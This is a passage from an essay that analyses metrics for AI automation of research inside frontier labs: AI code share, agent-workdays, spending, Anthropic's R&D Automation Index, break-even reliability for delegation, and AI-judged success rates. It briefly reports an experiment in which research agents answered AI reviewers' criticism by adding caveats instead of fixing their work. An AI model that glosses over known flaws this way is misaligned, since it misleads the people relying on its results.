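The eightfold rise in merged code suggests that the true share was higher, though. If Claude wrote 80% of the code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times everything that engineers merged before the rise. Even if Claude's share was 87%, the remainder would slightly exceed the entire old output. Engineers who now spend their days directing agents are unlikely to type more code than they did in 2024, and one Anthropic employee reported not having written any for about five months. Much of the remainder is probably auto-generated code, or Claude's work that the attribution system missed. Of the code written by either a person or Claude, Claude's share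 may well have been above 90% by May. In that case Redwood's range was about right, and reaching 90% took roughly two to four times as long as Amodei predicted.

Adoption delay may explain part of that error. Amodei knew what Anthropic's models could do, including the unreleased ones, about as well as anyone, yet he misjudged how soon the company would use them to write nearly all of its code. Differences between teams also suggest a delay. In the fall of 2025, some teams had AI writing 90% of their code while the company averaged about half, although everyone had access to the same models. The Claude Code team had estimated its own share at about 80% in the spring of 2025, roughly a year before the company as a whole reported that level.

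But teams do different work. Claude Code was a small, new program that its developers built with Claude from early on, while other engineers look after large systems in which a mistake can crash a training run. Models might have been good enough for work on Claude Code in early 2025 but not for work on those larger systems until a year later. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was still worse than their own in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026. The year between the leading team and the company average is therefore better seen as an upper estimate of the adoption delay at this level, because some unknown part of it was spent waiting for better models.

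For programmers in general, the forecast was much further off. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* cites a survey by the software company Sonar of 1,149 people who write code or manage those who do. On average, they estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. Since that figure includes code that AI only helped with, the share AI wrote would be even further below the forecast.

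Redwood also complained that Amodei's remarks were too vague to check, and asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure with a definition. The June 2026 essay partly met this request, but it gives the share at only two points in time and describes the method in one footnote. Monthly figures back to 2024, using the same definition, would show when the share reached each level, and Anthropic could produce them with very little effort.

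### What a share leaves out

The share of code written by AI gives every line equal weight, whether it was hard or easy to write. Suppose an agent renames a function across 20,000 lines, while a researcher spends the same week finding the one line that has been spoiling a training run. AI wrote more than 99.9% of that week's code. Large, repetitive jobs like this are among the first that companies give to agents. Pichai's main example of faster work at Google is a migration, in which engineers move existing code to a new system, and migrations can involve enormous numbers of lines.

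The share also doesn't depend on who decided what to build. One engineer may dictate a program to an AI function by function and correct each one, which is AL2 on Epoch AI's scale because the human leads throughout. Another may give the AI a design document and come back to a finished, tested system, as Brockman says one of OpenAI's engineers now does, which is closer to AL4. AI has written nearly all of the lines in both cases, so a laboratory could move from the first way of working to the second, and rely on AI much more, without its code share changing.

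A further problem arises near the top of the scale, where the share runs out of room. Suppose that people go on writing as much code as they did before AI, and that AI's lines come on top:

| AI's share | AI lines per human line | Total code, compared with before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 2 times |
| 75% | 3 | 4 times |
| 90% | 9 | 10 times |
| 99% | 99 | 100 times |

If people keep writing the same amount of code, a rise in AI's share from 50% to 90% means the total has grown fivefold. A rise from 90% to 99% is only nine percentage points, but it means the total has grown tenfold. AI's share can also reach 90% with no extra code, if the total stays fixed and people write a tenth of what they used to. Anthropic seems to be somewhere between these cases, with much more code in total and less of it typed by hand.

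The ratio of AI lines to human lines avoids part of this problem because it has no upper limit. At Google, it rose from about one to three in October 2024 to one to one a year later and three to one in April 2026. The ratio tripled twice, the second time in roughly half as long, while the percentage rose by 25 points each time. But the ratio becomes very sensitive to attribution errors as human lines grow scarce. At a true AI share of 99%, records that credit one in a hundred of the AI's lines to humans would cut the measured ratio from 99 to about 49.

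The share of Google's code written by AI could not have kept rising by 25 points every six months for long, because it would have reached 100% in October 2026. In late October, EconoTimes was still citing the 75% figure from April. On the October earnings call, Pichai talked about volume instead. According to Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*, he said that teams working on Chrome, Ads and Search had used Google's new model, Gemini 4 Argon, to ship 35% more code with 30% fewer errors. The volume of code can keep growing after AI's share stops rising, but that again raises the question of how much the extra code is worth.

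## Agent hours, spending and research led by AI

A laboratory can also measure its use of AI by how long its agents run and what they would cost a customer. Neither figure has an upper limit, so both can keep rising after AI writes nearly all of the code. Both also include work that produces no code, such as watching a training run overnight. OpenAI has published the most figures of this kind, in its reports of September and November 2026. Anthropic has tried to estimate how much of its research Claude leads, which is more ambitious.

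### Agent-workdays at OpenAI

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labor. Before June, its agents ran for fewer total hours than its people worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* converts the August figure to 24.8 agent-hours per eight-hour human day, or about one agent running around the clock.

The November report gives 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher for October, which looks like a rise of 84% in two months. But the two figures have different denominators. In September OpenAI divided the agents' time by the time people worked. In November it divided by the number of researchers and by calendar days, weekends included. Someone who works five eight-hour days a week puts in 5/7 of a workday per calendar day, so the October figure in the earlier terms is

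5.7 × 7/5 ≈ 8.0 agent-workdays per human workday

On this basis, use grew about 2.6-fold between mid-August and October. The conversion is rough, since the 8.0 would fall to 6.4 if researchers worked ten hours a day and would rise a little if holidays were counted. It does seem to work for May. The Russian technology site iXBT, in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), describes the increase as starting from 0.5 per calendar day. That converts to 0.7 per human workday, which fits OpenAI's statement that people still worked more hours than agents did before June.

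*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) cautions that August's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays does not mean research is going three times as fast. Running time can grow without any more useful work. If waiting counts as running, an agent that checks a ten-hour training run every few minutes logs 1.25 agent-workdays for perhaps half an hour of activity. A researcher who sets five agents on the same problem and keeps the best answer logs five times the hours for one result. An agent that gets stuck repeating the same steps also logs more hours than one that finishes the task.

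The measure can also fall when models get faster. If a new model does every job in half the time, agent-workdays halve, even though staff rely on agents as much as before.

One sign of AI use at OpenAI is harder to inflate. The number of new questions that researchers post each day in one of the company's main internal technical support channels has fallen in 2026. Attendance has also declined at several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team has stopped holding them. As far as OpenAI knows, the questions have not moved to another channel staffed by people. An agent idling overnight would not reduce the number of questions, though better documentation or a more stable computing cluster could.

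### The median researcher and the heaviest users

OpenAI also values its researchers' use of agents at the prices it charges customers. (What this use costs OpenAI itself, in chips that could be doing something else, is a separate matter.) It ranks researchers by usage and reports the one in the middle and the one at the 90th percentile, whom only a tenth of colleagues exceed:

| 2026 | Median, per day | 90th percentile, per day | Ratio |
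|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-August | over $600 | over $7,000 | about 12 |
| September | $1,500 | $11,000 | about 7 |
| October | $2,400 | $23,000 | about 10 |

OpenAI concludes in its November report that the heaviest users are pulling further ahead. The ratio of the 90th percentile to the median did rise from September to October, but it had fallen from August to September, when the median grew about 2.5-fold and the 90th percentile about 1.6-fold. Three months are too few to establish a trend, and the August ratio is rough because OpenAI gives both amounts only as "more than" a round number. The ratio remained large while the median quadrupled.

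These people work at one company and have broadly similar access to models and tools, so access probably explains little of a tenfold gap. Differences between their jobs may explain more. OpenAI uses "researcher" for any member of its research organization, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and a manager who spends the day in meetings has less work to give to agents than someone who runs hundreds of tests. A breakdown by job would show how much of the gap remains among people who do the same work, and that remaining gap would be the best evidence of uneven adoption.

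The gap can also be expressed as a delay. The 90th percentile was about $7,000 a day in mid-August. If the median keeps growing by 62% a month, as it did in October, it will reach that level shortly before Christmas, about four months later. OpenAI's staff probably had GPT-6 Astra only about six weeks before its public release, so the typical researcher may be further behind colleagues who are heavy users than customers are behind OpenAI in getting a new model. However, growth may not continue at October's pace, and some people's jobs may never require spending $7,000 a day.

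The $2,400 is the median, and the average must be considerably higher, although some press reports, including Infobae's, describe $2,400 as what the average researcher uses. Even if the lower half of researchers spent nothing, the next 40% spent exactly $2,400 and the top tenth spent exactly $23,000, the average would be $3,260. A more realistic assumption is that spending follows a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale that is common for such lopsided data. The average would then be around $11,000, and the top tenth would account for about two thirds of the total. If only that tenth doubled its use, the company's total would rise by about two thirds and the median would not change.

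The figure of 5.7 agent-workdays is also an average. If hours were spread as unevenly as dollars, the median researcher's agents would run for little more than one workday per calendar day.

When staff switch to a more expensive model that does the job no better, spending rises but the amount of useful work doesn't. Counting tokens avoids this problem. The typical OpenAI research employee's token output had risen 124-fold since December, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work*. But token counts also rise when a model reasons at greater length or when several agents each work through the same files. OpenAI's researchers don't pay for their agents themselves, so they have reason to start one on any job with even a small chance of being useful. The last few hundred dollars of daily spending may therefore produce very little useful work.

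Research staff at OpenAI seem to value their coding agents highly overall, though. OpenAI asked 101 people in its research organization what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. The choice was hypothetical, and people tend to overstate what they would give up in such cases, but they probably wouldn't have given these answers if the agents mostly wasted their time.

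### Several agents at once

OpenAI also tracks the share of researchers who run four or more agents at once. That share has risen through the year and passed two thirds by mid-October, when more than 10% were running at least 16. These figures are daily peaks. An average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher equals only about 1.9 agents running around the clock, which means many researchers must reach four for part of the day and run far fewer the rest of the time.

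The count includes subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to help with its task. If a researcher asks one question and the agent splits it among three subagents for two minutes, the researcher has run four agents at once. If OpenAI changed Codex to split up tasks more readily, many researchers could immediately pass the threshold without requesting any more work. Counting only the agents that people start themselves would better indicate how many jobs a researcher is supervising.

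Anthropic publishes a total instead. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform. Any agents on other platforms would be additional.

This is far more than OpenAI's figures would suggest. Thirty thousand agents running around the clock produce 90,000 agent-workdays per calendar day. At OpenAI's rate in the same month, about 2.2 per researcher per calendar day (3.1 × 5/7), that would have taken about 40,000 researchers. Anthropic surely has far fewer. Either its staff used agents many times as heavily as OpenAI's did, or the two companies define a running agent differently.

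Another of Anthropic's figures makes the difference in meaning more likely. The company analyzed more than a billion decisions that its agents made in August. If these were roughly all of the decisions by those 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour, or one every 80 seconds. A coding agent that is working steadily often runs several commands a minute, so many of the 30,000 may have been waiting for a test to finish or for a person to reply. An agent that someone forgets to close also adds to the count without doing any work.

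### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

Hours, dollars and numbers of agents all leave out who is in charge of the work. Anthropic tries to measure this with its R&D Automation Index, a prototype that it published on 17 September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index works roughly as follows:

1. Anthropic goes through internal work records, including messages on Slack, to establish what R&D work the company is doing.
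2. It rates each task on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 to AL5. Claude generates some of the ratings.
3. It weights each task by human working time, so that a week-long job counts for more than a ten-minute one.
4. The index is the share of the total weight at a given level or above.

By August, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from under 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, meaning Claude either led the work or did large parts of it under close human direction. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Claude as collaborating on about 90% of staff's work, but that share includes the 26% it led. Claude collaborated on between 64% and 74% of the work without leading it.

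None of the work was at AL5, which, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, would also require Claude to deploy its solutions without a human. In an example from Anthropic that falls just short of AL5, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and then asked an engineer whether to deploy it. If the engineer always says yes, Anthropic could move such repairs to AL5 by giving Claude permission to deploy them, with no change in what Claude can do.

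A task may also move from AL3 to AL4 if a researcher stops reading an agent's intermediate steps and looks only at the final result, even if the result gets slightly worse. The index can therefore rise either because Claude does more or because people supervise less.

An imagined laboratory with a thousand hours of work a week shows how much depends on the method:

| Work | Hours if people did it by hand | Level |
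|---|---|---|
| Deciding what to train | 100 | AL2 |
| Designing experiments | 200 | AL3 |
| Writing code | 400 | AL3 |
| Monitoring runs | 200 | AL4 |
| Writing memos | 100 | AL4 |

AI leads 30% of this work, and 90% is at AL3 or above, which is close to Anthropic's result. If people spent only a tenth of the old time on monitoring and memos because AI leads both, an index weighted by the hours people still put in would show AI leading only 4% of the work (30 hours out of 730). The tasks that a laboratory has handed over most completely would barely count. Weighting tasks by the time they would take by hand avoids this, but someone has to guess that time for work that people no longer do by hand.

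The share of work led by AI also depends on what work a company does. In a comment on Redwood Research's blog, written before Anthropic published the index, a reader objected to any measure of the "fraction of work done by AIs" because having AI changes that mix of work. If the imagined laboratory's staff started asking AI for weekly reports that nobody reads and that would take 300 hours by hand, AI's share would rise from 30% to 46% without the laboratory making any more progress.

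The ratings are subjective and are probably the weakest part of the index. Much of Anthropic's work is rated AL3, one level below the cutoff. If a new version of Claude rated slightly more leniently and moved a tenth of that work up a level, the index would rise by six or seven points. Claude is also rating Claude's work, and may share its blind spots about which jobs it really led. Leniency alone can hardly explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it could explain much of the change from month to month. Anthropic could test for it by having the same version of Claude rate the February and August records together, with the dates removed.

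Claude led almost none of the work when staff got Mythos Preview on 24 February, and about a quarter of it six months later. If Mythos Preview could have led that quarter when it arrived, the delay in reaching that share was six months. But some of the work may have needed the better models that staff presumably had by August, so six months is an upper limit.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to its own employees'. These evaluators could rate a random sample of tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. It would also help if OpenAI published the same kind of index, because the two companies' current figures can't be compared. Anthropic intends to keep publishing its measurements. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls, Outside Research Group*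 (2026) quotes a 5 November post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who promises the company's own analysis of how fast it is progressing "in the coming weeks".

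## How reliable a model must be before staff rely on it

Researchers can use agents heavily even when the agents often fail. In October 2026, when OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day, the company's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Agents like these can save researchers a lot of time or waste it, depending mainly on how quickly researchers can check the work and how much damage a missed mistake does.

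### A break-even rule

Suppose a task takes a researcher T hours by hand. If she gives it to an agent instead, she spends r hours writing instructions and checking the result, which passes her check with probability p. If it doesn't pass, she throws it away and does the task herself, which takes T hours on top of the r she has already spent. On average, delegation costs her

r + (1 − p)T

hours. This is less than T when

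p > r/T

If a task takes a researcher four hours by hand, and instructing the agent and checking its work take one, the agent must succeed more than 25% of the time to save her time. An agent that succeeds half the time then takes up three hours of her time on average, including doing the task by hand when it fails, and saves her one. But if instructing and checking take two and a half hours, the threshold rises to 62.5%. The same agent then takes up four and a half hours on average, so she would be right not to use it.

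Her check will sometimes miss something. Let u be the chance that she accepts a result with a serious mistake in it, and H the hours that such a mistake eventually costs, perhaps because her team has to repeat a set of experiments. Delegation now saves time when

p > (r + uH)/T

With T = 4 and r = 1 as before, suppose she misses a mistake in one attempt out of ten (u = 0.1) and each missed mistake wastes two working days (H = 16). The threshold is then (1 + 1.6)/4, or 65%. This includes flawed results, because p counts everything that passes her check. An agent at the threshold therefore does sound work in 55% of attempts, makes a mistake she misses in 10%, and produces work she rejects in 35%.

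### Why use can jump

With these numbers, an agent with a 60% success rate loses the researcher 12 minutes per task on average, and one with a 70% success rate saves her 12 minutes. A modest improvement therefore takes her from never delegating this kind of task to always delegating it.

As a model improves, delegation across a laboratory rises more sharply when staff have similar thresholds. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 55% and 75%, a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70% increases the share of staff who delegate the task from a quarter to three quarters. If they are spread evenly between 5% and 95%, the same improvement adds only 11 percentage points to that share.

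Long tasks make jumps more likely because small errors accumulate. Suppose an agent must get all 20 steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 97% of the time, it completes the task 54% of the time. At 98% per step, a difference that someone testing single steps would hardly notice, it completes the task 67% of the time, which is just above the researcher's threshold.

People also have to find out that the model has improved. Even if an agent succeeds at 70% of attempts, about one person in eleven will see it fail on both of their first two tries. Some of them will probably go back to doing the task by hand and not try again until the next model comes out. This can delay adoption for months after the model has become reliable enough to use.

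### Cheap checks and skipped checks

Better checking can lower the threshold about as much as a better model can raise the success rate. Suppose an automatic test cuts the time staff spend instructing the model and checking its work from an hour to 15 minutes, and also halves the chance of a missed mistake. The threshold then falls from 65% to about 26%. This is one reason to expect laboratories to use agents early and heavily for code with good tests, and later for experiment design, which nobody can test in seconds.

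Reading more carefully by hand is less worthwhile. If the researcher spends another half hour on each result and catches half of the mistakes she used to miss, she catches an extra mistake in 5% of attempts. Each catch avoids 16 hours of damage but requires four hours to redo the task. The extra reading therefore saves an average of 36 minutes per attempt, slightly more than the 30 minutes it takes.

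The same reasoning gives the success rate at which the researcher can stop checking the agent's work. Suppose a half-hour check would catch every mistake, and the researcher loses 16 hours to each mistake she misses and four to each one she catches. Skipping the check saves time only if the agent fails in fewer than about 4% of attempts (0.5/12). She might therefore start using an agent when it succeeds 65% of the time, or even 25%, but should keep checking its work until it succeeds about 96% of the time. This would explain why Anthropic's staff used Claude in most of their daily work in 2025 while more than half of them said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of it.

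### Where the rule is too simple

The rule treats a failed attempt as worthless, but a researcher can often correct it faster than she could start over. If correcting a failure takes k hours, the threshold becomes

p > 1 − (T − r)/k

when she misses no mistakes. With T = 4, r = 1 and k = 2, this is negative: even if every attempt fails, instructing, checking and correcting take three hours instead of four. Failures can also cost more than the original task. In a Stack Overflow survey that Tunguz cites, 45% of developers said that debugging AI-generated code took longer than writing the code by hand. They could always throw the code away, of course, but people often discover how bad the problem is only after hours of trying to fix it. If k is six hours, the threshold is 50%.

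Another assumption is that p is the same for every task. In METR's results for GPT-5, the model always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others, even when the tasks were of similar length. A researcher who could tell in advance which tasks it would complete could rely on it almost completely for those, instead of having to treat it as unreliable for all her work. Staff presumably learn to make this distinction, among other things, during the adoption delay.

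The rule also counts only the researcher's own hours. It leaves out the cost of running the agent, the time colleagues spend reviewing the work, and any benefit from having the work done overnight. It applies only if she would otherwise do the task herself. If nobody would have done it, a failure that she notices wastes only the r hours spent on instructions and checking, so even an agent that usually fails may be worth trying.

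Finally, averages can hide rare disasters. A type of mistake that wastes 16 hours on average might waste no time in 99 cases and 1,600 hours in the hundredth. A team preparing an expensive training run would reasonably demand more reliability than the rule implies.

### 50% and 80% horizons

The break-even rule shows why a single time horizon says little about how much work staff will hand over. METR's 50% horizon suits a task with cheap checks and mild consequences, whereas the 80% horizon is closer to what a researcher needs when missed mistakes are expensive. The two have been far apart:

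| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 14 h 30 min | 1 h 3 min | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | at least 16 h | about 4 h | at least 4 |

The 80% figure for GPT-5 comes from *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post written when the model was released, and the 80% figure for Mythos Preview comes from Naam. Opus 4.6 is the latest model here with an estimate for both horizons, since METR could give only a lower bound for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon. Anthropic later cited about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 instead of 14 and a half. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra presumably also have a wide gap between the two horizons.

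Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon doubled while the 80% horizon hardly changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concludes that the newer model excelled mainly on longer tasks. That winter, people who were content with 50% reliability therefore had a very good reason to hand over longer tasks than before, while those who needed 80% had little reason to.

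The success rate that staff require greatly affects how long a task is worth delegating to Opus 4.5. The model's two horizons imply a rather flat success curve (b is about 0.58 in the formula given earlier, instead of 1). On that curve, it succeeds at 65% of tasks that take a person an hour and 40 minutes, and at 25% of tasks that take about 31 hours. If instructing, checking and the expected damage from missed mistakes all grow in proportion to task length, lowering the threshold from 65% to 25%, the two values in the example, makes tasks almost nineteen times as long worth delegating. The 31-hour figure is an extrapolation well beyond most of the tasks that METR had at the time, so only the rough size of this difference is meaningful.

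The ratios are also uncertain. METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon of Opus 4.5 ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, according to the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. One commenter on the post points out that the model succeeded at about a quarter of two-to-four-hour tasks but about half of four-to-sixteen-hour tasks. The commenter also suspects that a few odd failures on very short tasks pulled down the 80% horizon. If so, part of the wide ratio reflects METR's choice of tasks, which matters a lot in general. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that a new set of tasks and new test software raised the 50% horizon of GPT-5 by 55% and that of Opus 4.5 by 11%. The first two rows of the table use the old set.

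The 80% horizon seems to have grown roughly ninefold between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview, with rapid growth in early 2026. Staff who need a model to be highly reliable before they use it would have gained more in those few months than in all of 2025. Anthropic's code output per contributor more than doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but most of that rise probably came before staff got Mythos Preview in late February. This suggests that many engineers were willing to use agents well before the 80% horizon reached several hours.

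### Success rates at OpenAI

Laboratories can also measure reliability on the tasks that their own staff delegate. OpenAI estimated how often its agents completed research tasks without human intervention, and grouped the tasks by how long they would take a person:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |

In the simplest version of the break-even rule, p > r/T, delegation saves time as long as instructing and checking take less than p × T. For a three-hour task, that limit rose from 41 minutes in March to 83 in October, and for a six-hour task it rose from 47 to 126. So longer tasks can be better to delegate even though agents fail at them more often, provided they don't take much longer to explain and check.

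Fitting the success curve to each month's two rates, with three and six hours as the typical lengths, gives rough estimates of the horizons at OpenAI. The 50% horizon rises from about 54 minutes to 2 hours 20 minutes, but the 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 17. These estimates are uncertain because each curve is fitted to only two points and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of the data. However, Naam's estimate of the 80% horizon at OpenAI is similar, at 16 minutes after adjusting for impossible requests and faulty tools. His estimate for Google is nine minutes. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than in forecasts based on METR's chart.

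Sixteen minutes is a fifteenth of the four hours that Mythos Preview achieved on METR's tasks. Part of this gap arises because METR times outsiders, who may take up to ten times as long as an expert in the field. A job that takes an outsider three hours might take an OpenAI researcher 20 minutes, so OpenAI would classify it as a 20-minute task. But Naam extrapolates METR's trend to newer models and estimates a 33-fold gap, which expert speed alone can't explain. The rest presumably comes from complications that METR's tasks leave out, such as vague instructions and unusual internal software.

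OpenAI's agents are much more reliable at some kinds of work than at others:

| Kind of work | Success without help, August to October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing inference and serving code | 25% |

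The figures for technical questions and environments come from *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, and the figure for research infrastructure comes from TechRadar. Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

We can't tell from these rates alone which work is readiest to delegate, because the thresholds differ too. Suppose watching a run takes a person several hours, while reading an agent's alerts takes a few minutes. If most failures are false alarms, the threshold may be only a few percent, and a 79% success rate would be far above it. If the agent sometimes misses a fault that wastes a night of computing, the threshold is much higher. Launching a run might take a person half an hour, while explaining the task to an agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes. The threshold would then be 50% before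 counting any missed mistakes, and a success rate of 35% would not be enough.

All six rates are well below the 96% at which the researcher in the example could stop checking. According to Infobae, OpenAI's researchers still complain of "AI slop" that someone has to review closely before the company scales it up.

### Success with some help

An agent that fails OpenAI's test may still save time, because the November figures count only tasks that it completed alone. OpenAI's September report also counted tasks that succeeded with help, and found that people had intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months.

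If that were still true in October, the 35% of such tasks that agents completed alone would be less than half of all successes, so the success rate with help would be above 70%. The true figure could be quite different, since agents may have needed less help by then and OpenAI had changed its method. But the calculation shows how much success rates with and without help can differ.

The break-even rule depends more on how long an intervention takes than on whether one occurred. Typing "use the other dataset" and spending three hours rewriting the agent's code are both interventions, and OpenAI doesn't separate them. The median time people spend on each successful task would better indicate how much time agents save, and it could be estimated from the same session records.

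### What an AI judge can see

Anthropic reports much higher success rates than OpenAI. On the most open-ended tasks that its staff gave to Claude Code, Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. These tasks have no clear specification, and the engineer doesn't know in advance what the answer looks like.

Both companies used AI to rate the results, because people could not read so many sessions. At Anthropic, a separate Claude judged each session and counted it as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that looked for evidence of what happened in each task. OpenAI sorted the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out tasks whose outcome remained uncertain.

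Leaving out uncertain cases can distort the success rate. If 40 tasks out of 100 succeed, 40 fail and 20 are unclear, the reported rate is 50%, but the true rate could be from 40% to 60%. It is probably toward the lower end, because a clear success, such as a program that passes its tests, is easier to confirm than a mediocre analysis. The time estimates can also be wrong. If the AI overestimates how long easy tasks would take a person, some of them are counted as four-to-eight-hour tasks and raise the success rate for that group.

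A judge that looks for corrections may also wrongly count a session without any as a success. The engineer might have closed it because she had given up on Claude and decided to fix the problem herself. People notice other mistakes only weeks later, when they build on the result. In the break-even rule, Anthropic's 76% is at best an estimate of p, the share of results that users accept. Neither company publishes u, the share of results with mistakes that users miss, even though a u of 10% raised the threshold by 40 percentage points in the example.

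Experts who spend more time on a result can reach a very different verdict. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026) describes an experiment by a team based mainly at Princeton. The team asked the researchers who wrote two unpublished AI papers for their main research questions, then gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and AI use to answer them. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and unambiguously rejected both.

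The agents had used AI reviewers, which found many of the same problems that the experts found later. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their findings instead of changing course. So AI reviewers can sometimes recognize weak research, and the main problem here was how the agents responded to the criticism. The evidence comes from only two papers, and the experts knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach.

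It is also consistent with Anthropic's 76%. Much of what Anthropic calls open-ended is debugging, such as finding out why training jobs crash. The engineer may not know the cause, but she can see whether the crashes stop. A research paper has no such signal, so checking it takes far longer and mistakes are easier to miss. Under the break-even rule, an agent would therefore need a higher success rate to be worth using on a paper, but its success rate there is probably lower.

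### What staff choose to delegate

EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) repeats OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. Such a change could in principle explain the whole rise in the agents' success rates.

Suppose an agent succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones, and never improves. Its success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks would still rise from 23% to 46% if the share of easy ones went from 16% to 45%. Such a large shift doesn't seem impossible in seven months, as researchers learn what agents are good at. Anthropic's rise from 26% to 76% would require the easy share to go from 20% to about 83%, which is harder to believe. Anthropic warns only that changes in workload can cause short-term fluctuations.

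The bias can also go the other way. Suppose a new model raises success from 80% to 90% on easy tasks and from 20% to 40% on hard ones. Staff then delegate many more hard tasks, so easy tasks fall from half of the total to a tenth. The overall success rate drops from 50% to 45%, even though the new model is better at both kinds of task.

The break-even rule gives some reason to expect this second pattern. When a model improves, the tasks that become worth delegating have only just passed their thresholds, and agents will often be less reliable at these than at the tasks staff already delegate. OpenAI's September report says that researchers were delegating more high-level and longer work. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task can be routine or very hard. The models probably became much more reliable in 2026, but the rates could overstate or understate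 the improvement. OpenAI could find out which by giving its October agents a random sample of the tasks that researchers delegated in March.

The rates also exclude tasks that staff did not delegate. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that OpenAI measures success on delegated tasks, whereas Anthropic's index measures how much of the company's research Claude leads. If OpenAI's researchers gave agents a third of their two-to-four-hour tasks in October, agents completed only about 15% of all such tasks on their own.

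## Integration, checking and trust

The time a researcher spends instructing an agent and checking its work depends partly on the tools, documents and tests the laboratory has built around the model, which engineers call a harness. If the agent can't access the training code or run a test, someone has to paste in the code or run the test themselves. Under the definition of capability given earlier, a model counts as able to do a task once it could do it with the right tools, so the time spent building a harness is part of the adoption delay.

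The most detailed public account of building an environment for a coding agent comes from OpenAI. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team that started with an empty codebase in late August 2025 and chose to write no code by hand. Codex wrote everything, including the tests and documentation. Five months later the team had about a million lines of code and a product that hundreds of colleagues had used. Progress was slow at first, which Lopopolo attributes to the environment lacking the tools and structure Codex needed. He says that supplying them became the engineers' main job.

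### What an agent needs to launch a training run

In the earlier example, a team wants to compare two small models, one trained on its old data and one on cleaned data. A researcher would edit a configuration file for each run, reserve chips on the cluster, submit the jobs and watch the first few minutes. What would an agent need in order to do the same?

The agent needs access to the training code, the data and the system that accepts jobs. If it can't submit jobs, the researcher has to submit its file herself and paste back any error, much as engineers did with chatbots in 2023. Besides giving Codex the files, Lopopolo's team let it start a separate copy of the product for each change, operate that copy through a browser and search its logs, so it could reproduce a bug and confirm that its fix worked. For a training run, the equivalents are the cluster's error messages and the loss, a measure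 of the model's mistakes that should fall as training goes on.

Someone must also decide what the agent may do with this access. A team might let it start jobs on up to eight chips, require a researcher's approval for anything larger, and block it from stopping colleagues' jobs or deleting saved models. The cluster then has to distinguish the agent's jobs from those of the person the agent works for, which may mean giving agents their own accounts. Company-wide security limits also apply.

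Tests let the agent find mistakes before they waste much compute. It could train each model for 50 steps and stop if the loss doesn't fall. It could also confirm that the two configuration files differ only in their data, because a run with one wrong setting may finish without an error message and give a misleading result.

A result is easiest to check when there is something to compare it with. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a project in which agents rebuilt a genetics program in another programming language. The team ran the old and new versions on 10,000 short genetic sequences from yeast, and the results agreed more than 99.8% of the time. A new experiment has no earlier result to compare with, and the same report found that agents couldn't reliably judge whether their work was scientifically correct.

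Colleagues also know things like where the cleaned data moved last week, or which group of machines crashes at a certain setting. An agent can't use this knowledge if it exists only in people's heads or in a chat thread it can't read. Lopopolo's team first tried to put everything into one long instruction file, but the file crowded out the task and quickly went out of date. A file of roughly 100 lines that pointed to more detailed documents worked better.

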